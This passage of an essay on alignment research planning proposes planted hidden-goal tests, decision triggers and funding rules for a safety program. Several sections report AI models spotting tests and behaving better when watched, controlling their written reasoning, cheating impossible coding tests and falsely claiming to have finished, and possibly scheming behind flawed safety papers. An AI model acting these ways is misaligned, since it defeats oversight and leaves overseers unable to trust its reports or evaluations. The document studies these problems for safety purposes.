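Both hypotheses have respectable arguments behind them. Hubinger supports H1 by pointing out that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned without clearly getting better at not thinking about the act. But in reply to a comment, Hubinger conceded that internals may become harder to read as models develop more alien concepts, which supports H2.

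To test them, the 20 researchers could write down this procedure in December 2026. On December 1, 2027, colleagues outside line A will take the most capable model the program has access to and train a different hidden goal into each of ten copies. They will use only goals that line B's behavioral tests fail to reveal, because line A adds little if it finds what line B would have found anyway. Line A's staff will then have two weeks to search for the goals. They may refit their 2026 tools to the new model but not redesign them.

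- **H1:** the tools will find at least seven of the ten goals. Most of the staff should then work on line A.
- **H2:** the tools will find three or fewer. Most of the staff should then work on line B.
- **Neither:** the tools will find four to six, or will find one type of goal and miss another. The program should then rewrite its hypotheses before it moves many people.

If the program loses access to suitable models before the test, the result is void and the weights stay the same.

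As before, suppose the tools find each goal with probability 0.8 under H1 and 0.2 under H2. The simplest version of "neither" gives them an even chance with each goal. If the ten results are independent, the probabilities are:

| Goals found | If H1 is true | If H2 is true | If neither is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | 88% | 0.1% | 17% |
| 4–6 | 12% | 12% | 66% |
| 0–3 | 0.1% | 88% | 17% |

Leaving out "neither" can make a program far too confident. Suppose the weight on H1 is 0.6, the weight on H2 is 0.4 and the tools find six goals. That is two fewer than H1 predicts, but Bayes' rule still raises the weight on H1 to 0.96, because six is even less likely under H2. If the researchers had first given "neither" a weight of 0.15, taken proportionally from the other two, they would have ended with 0.58 on H1, 0.40 on "neither" and 0.02 on H2.

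If the payoffs under "neither" are halfway between those under H1 and H2, line A yields 60 a year and line B yields 55, so the program would lose little by leaving people where they are while it looks for a better explanation.

The test depends on two assumptions that the program should list separately. The first is that planted goals are about as hard to find as goals that models learn on their own. If someone finds a naturally occurring harmful goal by other means, the researchers can check whether line A's tools would have caught it. The second is that finding a harmful goal helps. Hubinger thinks people could become able to detect misaligned models reliably without a good way to fix them. Detection alone might still be enough to stop a release, but line A would be worth less. If line A's payoff under H1 fell from 100 to below about 77, line B would be better even with a probability of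 0.6 on H1.

### Theory and early-stage research

A theorist might object that nobody can plant ten goals to test an idea that is still being developed. Demanding predictions could also push the program toward questions with quick, measurable answers, whether or not they are important.

Early work needs coarser hypotheses and later dates. Plaut uses both theorems and experiments to study how an AI system can recognize that it is in an unfamiliar situation and what it should do then. He also lists problems that the agenda does not cover, such as harm that arises when several individually safe systems interact. The theoretical projects are meant to establish guarantees about systems that learn with or without asking for help. The experiments show how far practice is from such guarantees. In CoinRun, asking for help at random moments did better than several sophisticated methods for detecting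 unfamiliar situations, but it worked only because running to the wrong place did no harm.

A program could fund theory of this kind on the hypothesis that within two years it will produce a guarantee whose conditions a working system can meet. The rival hypothesis is that the conditions will remain too strict for any real system. The program can then judge which is closer to the truth, which will help it decide whether to extend the funding. This judgment will be rough, and making it only once, after two years, provides much less information than a series of tests. MIRI's yearly predictions were also rough, but they showed which research areas were falling short.

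Some worthwhile research won't fit even a coarse hypothesis. Shah and colleagues concentrate on methods that developers can use soon, but they also recommend investing in slower work, such as the mathematical foundations of agents. A program can pay for some of this from a reserve and accept that it will learn little about the work's value for several years.

### Making room for surprises

A list of hypotheses can also narrow people's attention. In the Everglades, managers planned around only one of three explanations for the loss of wading birds. Anthropic warned in 2023 that people doing purely theoretical research could fixate on problems that never arise or overlook large ones that do. A program that tests only the hypotheses on its list runs the same risk. The "neither" option helps, but it can show only that something is missing, not what it is, and only when the evidence appears in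 something the program already measures.

The program could therefore let two of its 20 people choose projects without tying them to any listed hypothesis. With the payoffs used earlier, taking two people off line A lowers the expected payoff by 6.8 units a year if they find nothing useful. Unexplained results would be a good place to start. Leike reports, for instance, that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on supervising hard tasks whose results people cannot easily score, and did not really know why. His best guess was that extra reasoning did not help on the tasks with known answers. Someone could test that guess and add it to the list if it held up.

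The program should also rewrite the whole list on a fixed date, such as the day the old statements expire. It should score the old predictions first and keep their wording, so that nobody can edit a hypothesis to fit a disappointing result. An earlier rewrite makes sense if a result was unlikely under every hypothesis on the list. Comparing weights alone would not reveal this, as with the mallard models. If the list contained only H1 and H2 and the tools found exactly five goals, that result would have had a probability of less than 3% under either hypothesis, but the weight on H1 would stay at exactly 0.6.

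## What should an alignment program monitor?

The planted-goal test checks whether current tools still work on new models. The 20 researchers also need to know whether line A is succeeding as research, and how much time they have before someone builds a model that could do irreversible harm. These three things can change independently. The tools could improve every year while each new model got harder to read, or H1 could be true but the tools could still be two years from practical use when a dangerous model arrived. A single progress score would not distinguish between these cases.

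### Success, assumptions and time

The program could judge line A as research by tracking how many hours it takes to audit a model and how many planted goals the tools find that simpler methods miss. For line B, it could track how often models misbehave in automated tests. Any such measure stops being useful near its ceiling. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. If line A's tools start finding every planted goal, colleagues will have to plant goals that are harder to find, and should keep a few old ones so that results from different years can be compared.

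The planted-goal test already checks the assumption behind line A. Line B depends partly on models writing out their reasoning where people can read it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of recent disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI, reports several signs that this is becoming less true. OpenAI found that as its models get better at predicting text, they can do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, and reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that the AI systems that watch for bad behavior will get stronger too. The findings are useful warnings, but they don't show how often a model leaves something important out of its written reasoning.

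Indicators of the time left often disagree. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, its index of general ability began rising 90% faster in April 2024, while the length of task that AI can complete, measured by METR, began growing 40% faster that October. A third indicator is a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that this error fell by about 0.022 a year for OpenAI's models from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Epoch AI's index has not sped up nearly as much.

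Public scores also lag behind labs' strongest models. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its strongest released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, while two unreleased models from September and November 2026 scored 181.8 and 186.3. An alignment program that follows only public releases should assume that labs already have stronger models. All these indicators measure how fast AI is improving, and nobody knows what score would make a model dangerous.

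### Safety scores that measure ability

In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything besides general ability. They scored dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined the results into one number per model, using the weighted average that best captured the differences between models. Then they measured how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that number. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment, and TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A lab could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing."

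Not every benchmark behaved this way. Stronger models did worse on a test that penalizes dangerous knowledge about weapons. The Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and what turns out to be true, improved almost in step with ability, while a measure of calibration alone hardly improved. The two can differ because a more accurate model can get a better Brier score without being better calibrated. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. One that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better (lower) Brier score of 0.09.

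Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report how its scores correlate with models' ability. In 2025, several of them released MASK, a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy. The test first establishes what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest.

A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability, because stronger models might really be safer. Kaplan argues they often are. Anthropic gave four models of increasing size the same later training and ran an automated audit for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better.

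| Model, from weakest to strongest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

If model strength made no difference, the four scores would fall in this order by chance one time in 24. Kaplan attributes the order to stronger models generalizing better from their alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest on a measure of whether a model detects that it is being tested.

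The program can decide how to divide staff without fully explaining the correlation. Labs will build stronger models anyway, so the program should credit line B only with improvement beyond what would be expected from a model's general ability.

### Models that recognize tests

By 2025 researchers had good evidence that models could often tell a test from real use. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That September, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of automated audits. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so the suspicion had been improving its results on them.

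Test awareness can greatly distort a trend. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test, but misbehaves in 10% of other cases. If it recognizes 20% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 8%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 60% of tests, they will measure 4% and might conclude that training had halved the problem, although behavior in real use had not changed. The four scores in the table might partly reflect this effect, but a rank on test awareness isn't enough to estimate how much.

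Tests still catch a lot of bad behavior. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites two examples that the labs published in spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. These figures are better read as minimums than as estimates of how models behave in general.

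A careless mistake can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system that writes an experiment to detect scheming (secretly pursuing a hidden goal) and gives the file a name that the model under test can see, "scheming_test.py." Such leaks matter less to line A, which does not rely on behavior.

### Ten papers with one mistake

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are mainly concerned with plans to have AI agents do most alignment research. They argue that such research could convince people that a dangerous model was safe even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. In one of their examples, an AI agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor is not scheming. Scheming looks very unlikely if the papers are treated as independent evidence. But all ten might rely on the theory that a model's behavior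 comes from a character it has learned to play, and if that theory is wrong, all ten could be wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the chance of scheming is initially 20%, and a favorable result has a probability of 0.8 if the model is not scheming and 0.4 if it is. Ten papers with independent favorable results reduce the chance of scheming to 0.02%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is false, in which case a scheming model would produce favorable results as often as one that is not scheming. The same ten papers then reduce the chance of scheming only to 2.5%, about 100 times the earlier figure. The first four papers alone reduce it to 3.8%, and papers that share the theory could never reduce it below 2.4%, however many the agent wrote.

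Human researchers share mistaken assumptions too, as physicists did about the ether. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect more shared mistakes from AI agents. Copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same errors. Training also rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers miss. And the agents can write far more papers than anyone has time to check. Physicists eventually found their mistake through experiments, but a lab that trusts a false safety assessment may release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

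Bowkis and colleagues show how shared errors can lead to badly wrong conclusions, but not how likely this is, because they do not measure how common shared errors are. A program can still take a simple precaution by listing the main assumptions beside each result and counting how much evidence would be left if each one failed. Reading only a few key papers makes the counting easier, but the count then depends on who chose them. The problem of shared errors also affects the planted-goal test, since the earlier calculations treated the ten planted goals as independent.

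### The argument over perplexity

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about this in late 2026.

Perplexity is roughly how many equally likely options a model is choosing among when it predicts the next piece of text. Labs usually report its logarithm, called loss, and lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed perplexity as a basis for the common limits described earlier. It is a good choice because it summarizes broad ability in one number, does not hit a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, and is available before the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn by being rewarded for good results.

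Kaplan agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but thought it would make a poor limit. Kaplan used OpenAI's models to show how much loss misses by leaving out reinforcement learning.

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates this gap from 19 open-weight models. Among models with equal perplexity, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of the best open models. If leading labs' models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

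Kaplan's next objection is that a lab can easily make its loss look worse. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a lab could change its training method in ways that raise it but hardly affect the finished product. To get a lower score for general ability, by contrast, the lab would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be very capable, yet its perplexity is infinite because it gives no probability to any text with a Z in it. They expect auditors to catch a trick this obvious but worry about subtler ones, such as changing how a model divides text into pieces. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that even honest differences of this kind make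 labs hard to compare.

The last objection is that a cap could make AI less safe by pushing labs toward more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic runs thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track models' general ability after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

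Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but would still welcome the limit, because labs could start with an imperfect standard and improve it. Kaplan's objections apply only if crossing a line has bad consequences for the lab. The alignment program could use OpenAI's published losses to decide when to prepare its next round of tests, and no lab would have a reason to distort those figures.

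The planted-goal test is more vulnerable to overfitting, because its results determine how many people work on line A. Line A's staff would naturally practice on last year's goals, and their tools could become good at finding that kind of goal and little else.

### Tests that are harder to fool

The usual protection is to hold some tests back. Colleagues outside line A should plant new types of goals each year and keep them secret until the audit is over. Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025, when it trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which did not, could talk to the model but could not see its internals or training data. The successful teams had access to both, so the exercise did not show how much each kind of access contributed.

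The line A test should therefore have a simple baseline. Other colleagues could spend the same two weeks looking for the goals using only conversation and a keyword search of the training data. Comparison with a simple baseline led DeepMind's team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The audit should also include blanks, which are copies retrained the same way but without a hidden goal. If the tools also indicate goals in the blanks, they are probably detecting the retraining.

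Bowkis and colleagues suggest using planted flaws to test reviewers too. One team would hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would look for them with AI assistance. Suppose the reviewers catch six of ten planted errors and also find 12 real ones. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, there were about 20 real errors and about eight remain. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by releasing tagged fish and counting how many turn up in the next catch. The true number of errors could be higher in AI-written papers, because AI systems make mistakes that people would not think to plant.

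Outside evaluators can check results that a lab has reasons to present favorably. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let some of them work inside the company, with access similar to employees', to test models before release. Anthropic says it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists such access among the principles that Amodei proposes for legislation, which would make it harder for a lab to withdraw the access. The alignment program could do something similar on a small scale by letting an outsider plant the goals and see every result, including those that line A's researchers would rather leave out.

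Published alignment research seldom gets this kind of check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. One person coded the papers in this small pilot, and its margin of error means that up to 28% of alignment papers could have independent checks. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles with a scoring system that journals, funders and labs could apply. The code is meant to make claims easier to check, not to certify any AI system as safe. It includes four levels of disclosure for results too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full.

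In an audit of eight papers, Navaie also found that researchers who describe their limitations in prose almost never quantify the remaining risk. For line A, researchers might usefully state that their tools, with full access to one model's internals, found eight of the ten goals planted in it by two methods. They might add that this result does not cover goals a model develops by itself, and that it applies only until the next record model appears.

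### One indicator and its error rate

The best single indicator for the 20 researchers to monitor is how many of ten planted goals line A's tools find after both behavioral tests and the simple baseline have missed them. As before, finding seven or more supports H1. If H2 were true and the results were independent, the tools would find seven or more only 0.1% of the time.

That figure is too good to believe. The colleagues who plant the goals might, for example, use similar wording in all their training documents, which would leave a trace that the tools can detect. Testing blanks would not reveal this flaw, because nobody plants anything in them. Suppose any one planting method has a 10% chance of such a flaw, and that when it does, the tools find each goal 90% of the time whichever hypothesis is true.

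| How colleagues plant the ten goals | Chance of seven or more if H2 is true | Chance of fewer than seven if H1 is true |
|---|---|---|
| One method, certainly sound | 0.1% | 12% |
| One method, 10% chance of a flaw | 10% | 11% |
| Two separate methods, five goals each, 10% chance of a flaw in each | 4% | 11% |

Planting 20 goals by a single method and requiring 14 would leave the false success rate at 10%. Splitting the same 20 goals between two methods would cut that rate by more than half, provided that the two teams work separately and don't share a bad habit.

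With two methods, a result of seven or more would raise the weight on H1 from 0.6 to 0.97 if H1 and H2 were the only possibilities. If the researchers also give "neither" a weight of 0.15, as in the earlier example, the weight on H1 rises from 0.51 to 0.89. Most of the remaining weight is then on "neither," because tools that find only half of all goals would still score seven or more about 27% of the time, through luck or a flaw in how the goals were planted.

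## What should make a program move its people and money, and who decides?

A good test changes what the 20 researchers believe about H1, but nobody has to act on the result. A decision trigger is meant to link the result to an action. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely. This promise includes an action, but no measurement that would change the company's mind and no date for checking.

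A complete trigger has six parts: an indicator, a threshold, a date, an action, an owner who has to take the action, and the reasons that would justify overriding it. At Glen Canyon, officials had a measurable threshold but often held no flood, because reaching it only required them to consider one. For line A, the researchers could write:

| Part | Line A's trigger |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Whether line A's tools find a goal hidden in the strongest model the program can access |
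| Threshold | Two misses in two tests, with separate teams planting the goals |
| Date | June 1 and December 1 each year |
| Action | Within a month, 18 people start moving to line B and two stay to keep testing |
| Owner | The program's director, who belongs to neither line |
| Grounds for override | An outside reviewer finds a fault in a test |

### One miss or two

Given the payoffs used earlier, line B is better once the probability of H1 falls below 4/9, so that is the threshold for moving. If a test with one planted goal is right 80% of the time, one miss lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.27, so it might seem that everyone should then move.

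But even if H1 is true, the tools will miss the goal 20% of the time. If the program runs two independent tests and moves people only when the tools miss both goals, the chance of wrongly moving them under H1 falls to 4%, but the chance of wrongly staying on line A under H2 rises from 20% to 36%. By Bayes' rule, a hit and a miss cancel out and leave the probability of H1 at 0.6, while two misses lower it to 0.09. The stricter rule is therefore right for any break-even point between 0.09 and 0.6, so the exact payoffs matter less than they seem to.

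Requiring a second miss before moving makes a wrongful move 16 percentage points less likely and wrongly staying 16 points more likely, so the better rule depends on which error loses more. Suppose the program will run for two more years, and anyone who changes lines loses half a year to retraining. If H1 is true, staying on A yields 200 and moving to B yields 75, so a wrongful move loses 125. If H2 is true, moving yields 90 and staying yields 40, so wrongly staying loses 50.

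| Rule | Wrongly moves if H1 is true | Wrongly stays if H2 is true | Expected loss over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never move | 0% | 100% | 20 |
| Move after one miss in one test | 20% | 20% | 19 |
| Move after two misses in two tests | 4% | 36% | 10 |

A program that moves everyone after a single miss does only slightly better than one that never moves anyone. A third test to break ties would reduce the expected loss by only another 0.3.

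These figures assume the tests are independent. Suppose half of the 20% risk of a false miss comes from a flaw that would spoil both tests, such as a training method that plants goals too weakly to leave a trace. The chance of a mistaken move is then 11% instead of 4%. The trigger therefore requires separate teams to plant the goals.

Acting on frequent tests also makes the program more likely to move people wrongly. Record models have been appearing about seven times a year. If the program tested each one and moved people after any miss, it would have a 79% chance of a wrongful move within a year, even if H1 stayed true. If it instead ran two fresh tests on each of two fixed dates, the chance would be 8%. The program can still test every new model, but it should use the extra results to improve the tools or prepare for the next decision.

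### Allowing for the time it takes to move

Work lost to retraining makes moving less attractive, so the program needs stronger evidence than the 4/9 threshold implies. With five years left, moving everyone is worthwhile only when the probability of H1 is below 0.38. That threshold falls to 0.29 with two years left and 0.12 with one.

The program can avoid much of this loss by preparing early, for example by advertising posts on line B or having a few people from line A learn its methods part-time. Once people are ready, the program loses little by moving them, and the break-even point returns to about 4/9. But preparation takes time, and the evidence can go out of date in the meantime.

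Suppose preparation takes six months, and in any six months there is a 20% chance that new AI models break tools that had been working. A probability of 0.56 today will fall to 4/9 by the time people are ready, so the program should start preparing at 0.56. If preparation takes a year, the program should start at 0.69, and since its current estimate is 0.6, it should have started already.

The same calculation shows why a trigger needs a date. If the program goes six months without a test, the probability of H1 falls from 0.6 to 0.48 even though nothing has gone wrong. That is below the six-month warning level, so the director should order a test or begin preparing.

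### What research funders do

Some funders already stop projects partway through. At ARPA-E, a U.S. government agency that funds risky energy technology, program directors have this power. They agree on milestones with each team, review progress every quarter, and can change a project's budget or schedule or end it early. *Know When to Fold 'Em*, a 2020 paper by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, describes the practice using the agency's internal records. ARPA-E shows that a public agency can give one person the authority to stop research, but not whether active management leads to better technology, because there was no comparable group of projects that it left alone. Directors usually serve for about three years, so they presumably also have less reason to protect old choices.

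Other evidence favors patience. In a 2011 paper, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute supports scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is fairly lenient at the first review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually fund a specific project for three to five years and are less forgiving when it fails.

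The economists followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed in the mid-1990s and compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had won similar early-career prizes. They estimated that an appointment raised a scientist's output by about 40% and nearly doubled the number of papers among the most cited 1%. The Howard Hughes scientists also published about a third more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

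The institute chose its scientists for their promise, so the two groups may have differed in ways the economists could not see. The institute also gave its scientists more money and freedom, so the results cannot be credited to tolerance of failure alone. Even so, the study is a good reason not to judge researchers on their first year's results.

A program can still use triggers. The Howard Hughes institute ended appointments only after a long period, and it gave scientists about two more years of support to wind down. AI models change too fast for an alignment program to give every line of research five years, but the program can distinguish a failed experiment from evidence against a hypothesis. If line A's first new tool does not work, its researchers should be free to try another. The trigger should apply only when their best tools fail to detect goals in new models.

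### A test on automated research

*PRIMESCIENTIST* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests adaptive allocation more directly, using AI agents. It describes a system that keeps several research plans and, after each experiment, either carries out another plan or revises one it has tried. The system chooses based on how well related plans have done and how much of the budget is left.

If one plan has a value of 0.8 and another has 0.4, the system is at first twice as likely to choose the better one, and 32 times as likely when only a fifth of the budget remains. It therefore explores widely while it can still use what it learns and concentrates on the best plans near the end.

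On 12 AI research tasks, PrimeScientist scored 10.3% higher on average than AutoResearch, a system that keeps revising a single line of work, and ran half as many experiments. However, Yu and colleagues ran each system only once per task, and excluding one task reduces the advantage to 3.7%. On six programming tasks, with three runs per system, the average scores were practically equal, but PrimeScientist needed 24% fewer experiments. Both systems had the same total budget for the text their AI models read and wrote, but PrimeScientist ran fewer experiments and used some of its budget on planning.

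The two systems differ in several ways, so the more relevant comparison is one in which only the rule for choosing plans changed.

| Rule for choosing the next plan | Average score on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Adapt to results and remaining budget | 0.598 |
| Always choose the best plan so far | 0.563 |
| Standard formula that adds a bonus for less-tested plans | 0.551 |
| Choose at random | 0.546 |

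The adaptive rule also had the highest average in a smaller experiment with repeated runs, 0.537 against 0.507 for the best fixed rule. But it came first on only three of six tasks, so its advantage is modest.

The system also has its own trigger, which drops a revised plan if it scores more than 0.05 below the current value of the plan it came from. On the 12 research tasks, the system ran every plan twice and kept the higher score, so a plan had to score badly both times to be dropped, which is close to the two-miss rule.

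AI agents can change plans without retraining, and their research tasks in the experiment were to rediscover published findings. Human researchers working on hidden goals have neither advantage, so the experiment can't show when the alignment program should close line A. It does support exploring more early in a program and less near its end.

### Conditional grants

In 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) made a $160 million grant, its largest ever for AI safety, to Resolution, a new alignment organization led by Geoffrey Irving. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organization needs.

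Holding back about a third of the money is sensible, because a new organization may not be able to use all of it. But Resolution could meet the published conditions, which concern its ability to grow, while its research was failing. Resolution says it will either make progress toward alignment that deserves more confidence or find evidence of why alignment is hard. Either outcome would have to satisfy a condition based on research, or Resolution would lose money for an honest negative result. For example, the funder could release part of the $52 million once outside reviewers agreed that a result, good or bad, had changed which line of work looked best.

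Funders now approve new grants very quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The funder approved the Resolution grant six weeks after the first conversation, and a $10 million grant for a new institute for mathematicians after 12 days. It expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety, security and related training in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025.

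Speed is valuable when AI may advance quickly, and people who know a project well are often the best judges of it. But the person who recommended a grant is poorly placed to decide that it has failed. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its growth, so following up on old grants competes with making new ones. A funder in this position could assign someone other than the recommender to check each large grant on a date set when the grant is made.

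Money can also disappear for reasons unrelated to research. Much AI safety funding depends on people whose wealth is tied to leading AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely those companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10%. Another suggested that the loss might matter less than it seems, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled.

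The alignment program should decide in advance what to cut if its reserves fall below, say, a year of spending. Otherwise it may cut whichever line of research has the less influential leader, even if the evidence favors that line.

### When a company rewrites its thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the best-known attempts to set triggers for AI. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of AI ability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

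The details had been changing, however.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Added a threshold for models that could greatly help moderately resourced state weapons programs |
| May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insiders from the threats that one security standard had to stop |
| February 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 |
| By August 2026 | Updated the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons |

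Anthropic called the May 2025 change minor. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic changed it for that reason or because it would be easier to meet.

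Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made a much larger change. It replaced the general promise to pause with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with outside review, and commitments that depend partly on competitors. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that this broke promises that many people had based important decisions on. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had presented the old policy as an explicit commitment and invited others to hold the company to it.

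A company can have good reasons to revise a promise it made in 2023. It knows much more about AI now, and pausing alone may do little good if competitors continue. Williams and Brown's double-loop learning calls for this kind of reconsideration. But others need a way to tell whether the people running a program have learned something or just want to avoid an unwelcome action.

One protection is to let a new threshold take effect only after the next decision has been made under the old one. Under that rule, the May 2025 amendment would not have applied to Claude Opus 4. The alignment program could rewrite its two-miss rule at any time, but it would have to follow the existing rule on the next June 1 or December 1. An urgent danger could justify making a rule stricter immediately.

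Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in place by July 2026, includes a changelog going back to the first version. Critics could identify the changes because the company had kept the old texts public.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, even though a document dated the day before said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold.

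Acting on a forecast makes sense when safeguards take months to build, for the same reason that the alignment program should prepare at 0.56. But outsiders can't check a company's expectations the way they can check a test score. A forecast should therefore be enough to start precautions early, but not to cancel an action that a test result requires.

### Who should decide

The person responsible for the trigger needs authority over both people and money. A committee with seats for line A and line B might let either side block a move, even though it would seem fairer. In duck hunting, for example, one flyway blocked a change that managers wanted to make to the objective. In a program of 20 people, a director can hear both sides and decide within two weeks.

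Someone other than the director should judge whether the test was sound. A reviewer from another organization can do this before anyone knows whether the trigger will lead to a move. Small institutes could review one another's tests, but they should avoid reviewers who depend on the same funder or are likely to apply for the jobs that a closure would create.

The leaders of the two lines will probably still disagree. Before a decision date, they could use a method that Seth Herd and a writer who uses the name cousin_it tried on a larger dispute, over whether to spend money on alignment or on slowing AI. Herd and cousin_it exchanged statements privately and revised them in response to each other until both were willing to stop. They report in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026) that they convinced each other on many points. Theirs was an easy case, because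 both had volunteered and wanted to understand each other.

No rule covers every case, so the director should be able to override the trigger, but only on grounds as narrow as the southern bluefin tuna commission's "exceptional circumstances". For line A, the director could override it if the planting method had left no goal in the model, but not because the researchers believe their next tool will be better.

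A director who overrides a move should publish the reason and state what result would then persuade them to move people. The override should expire on the next decision date. If the director overrode half of all moves at random, the expected loss in the earlier example would rise from 10 to 15, which would lose half the benefit of having a trigger.

### Money for tests and protection for staff

Testing is easy to cut because the loss does not show immediately, so the program should keep money for tests in a separate budget that neither research line can spend. A fixed quarterly amount would be easier to enforce than OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team.

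The budget can also be too large. In the two-year example, the two tests reduce the expected loss by about 10 units. One researcher on line A is expected to produce 6.8 units over the same period, so the tests are worthwhile only if they occupy fewer than about one and a half full-time researchers. The program should reserve enough for the second test before it runs the first, because after a single miss, running a prompt second test before deciding has an expected gain of about 22 units, compared with about 2 for moving everyone immediately.

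Leaving a few people on line A protects the program in case the move is a mistake. The two researchers who stay can test later models, keep the tools working, and help rebuild the line if H1 turns out to be true. The other 18 can move in groups, starting with those who have already learned line B's methods. But if the director moves five people and postpones the rest indefinitely, the program has in effect overridden its trigger without giving a reason.

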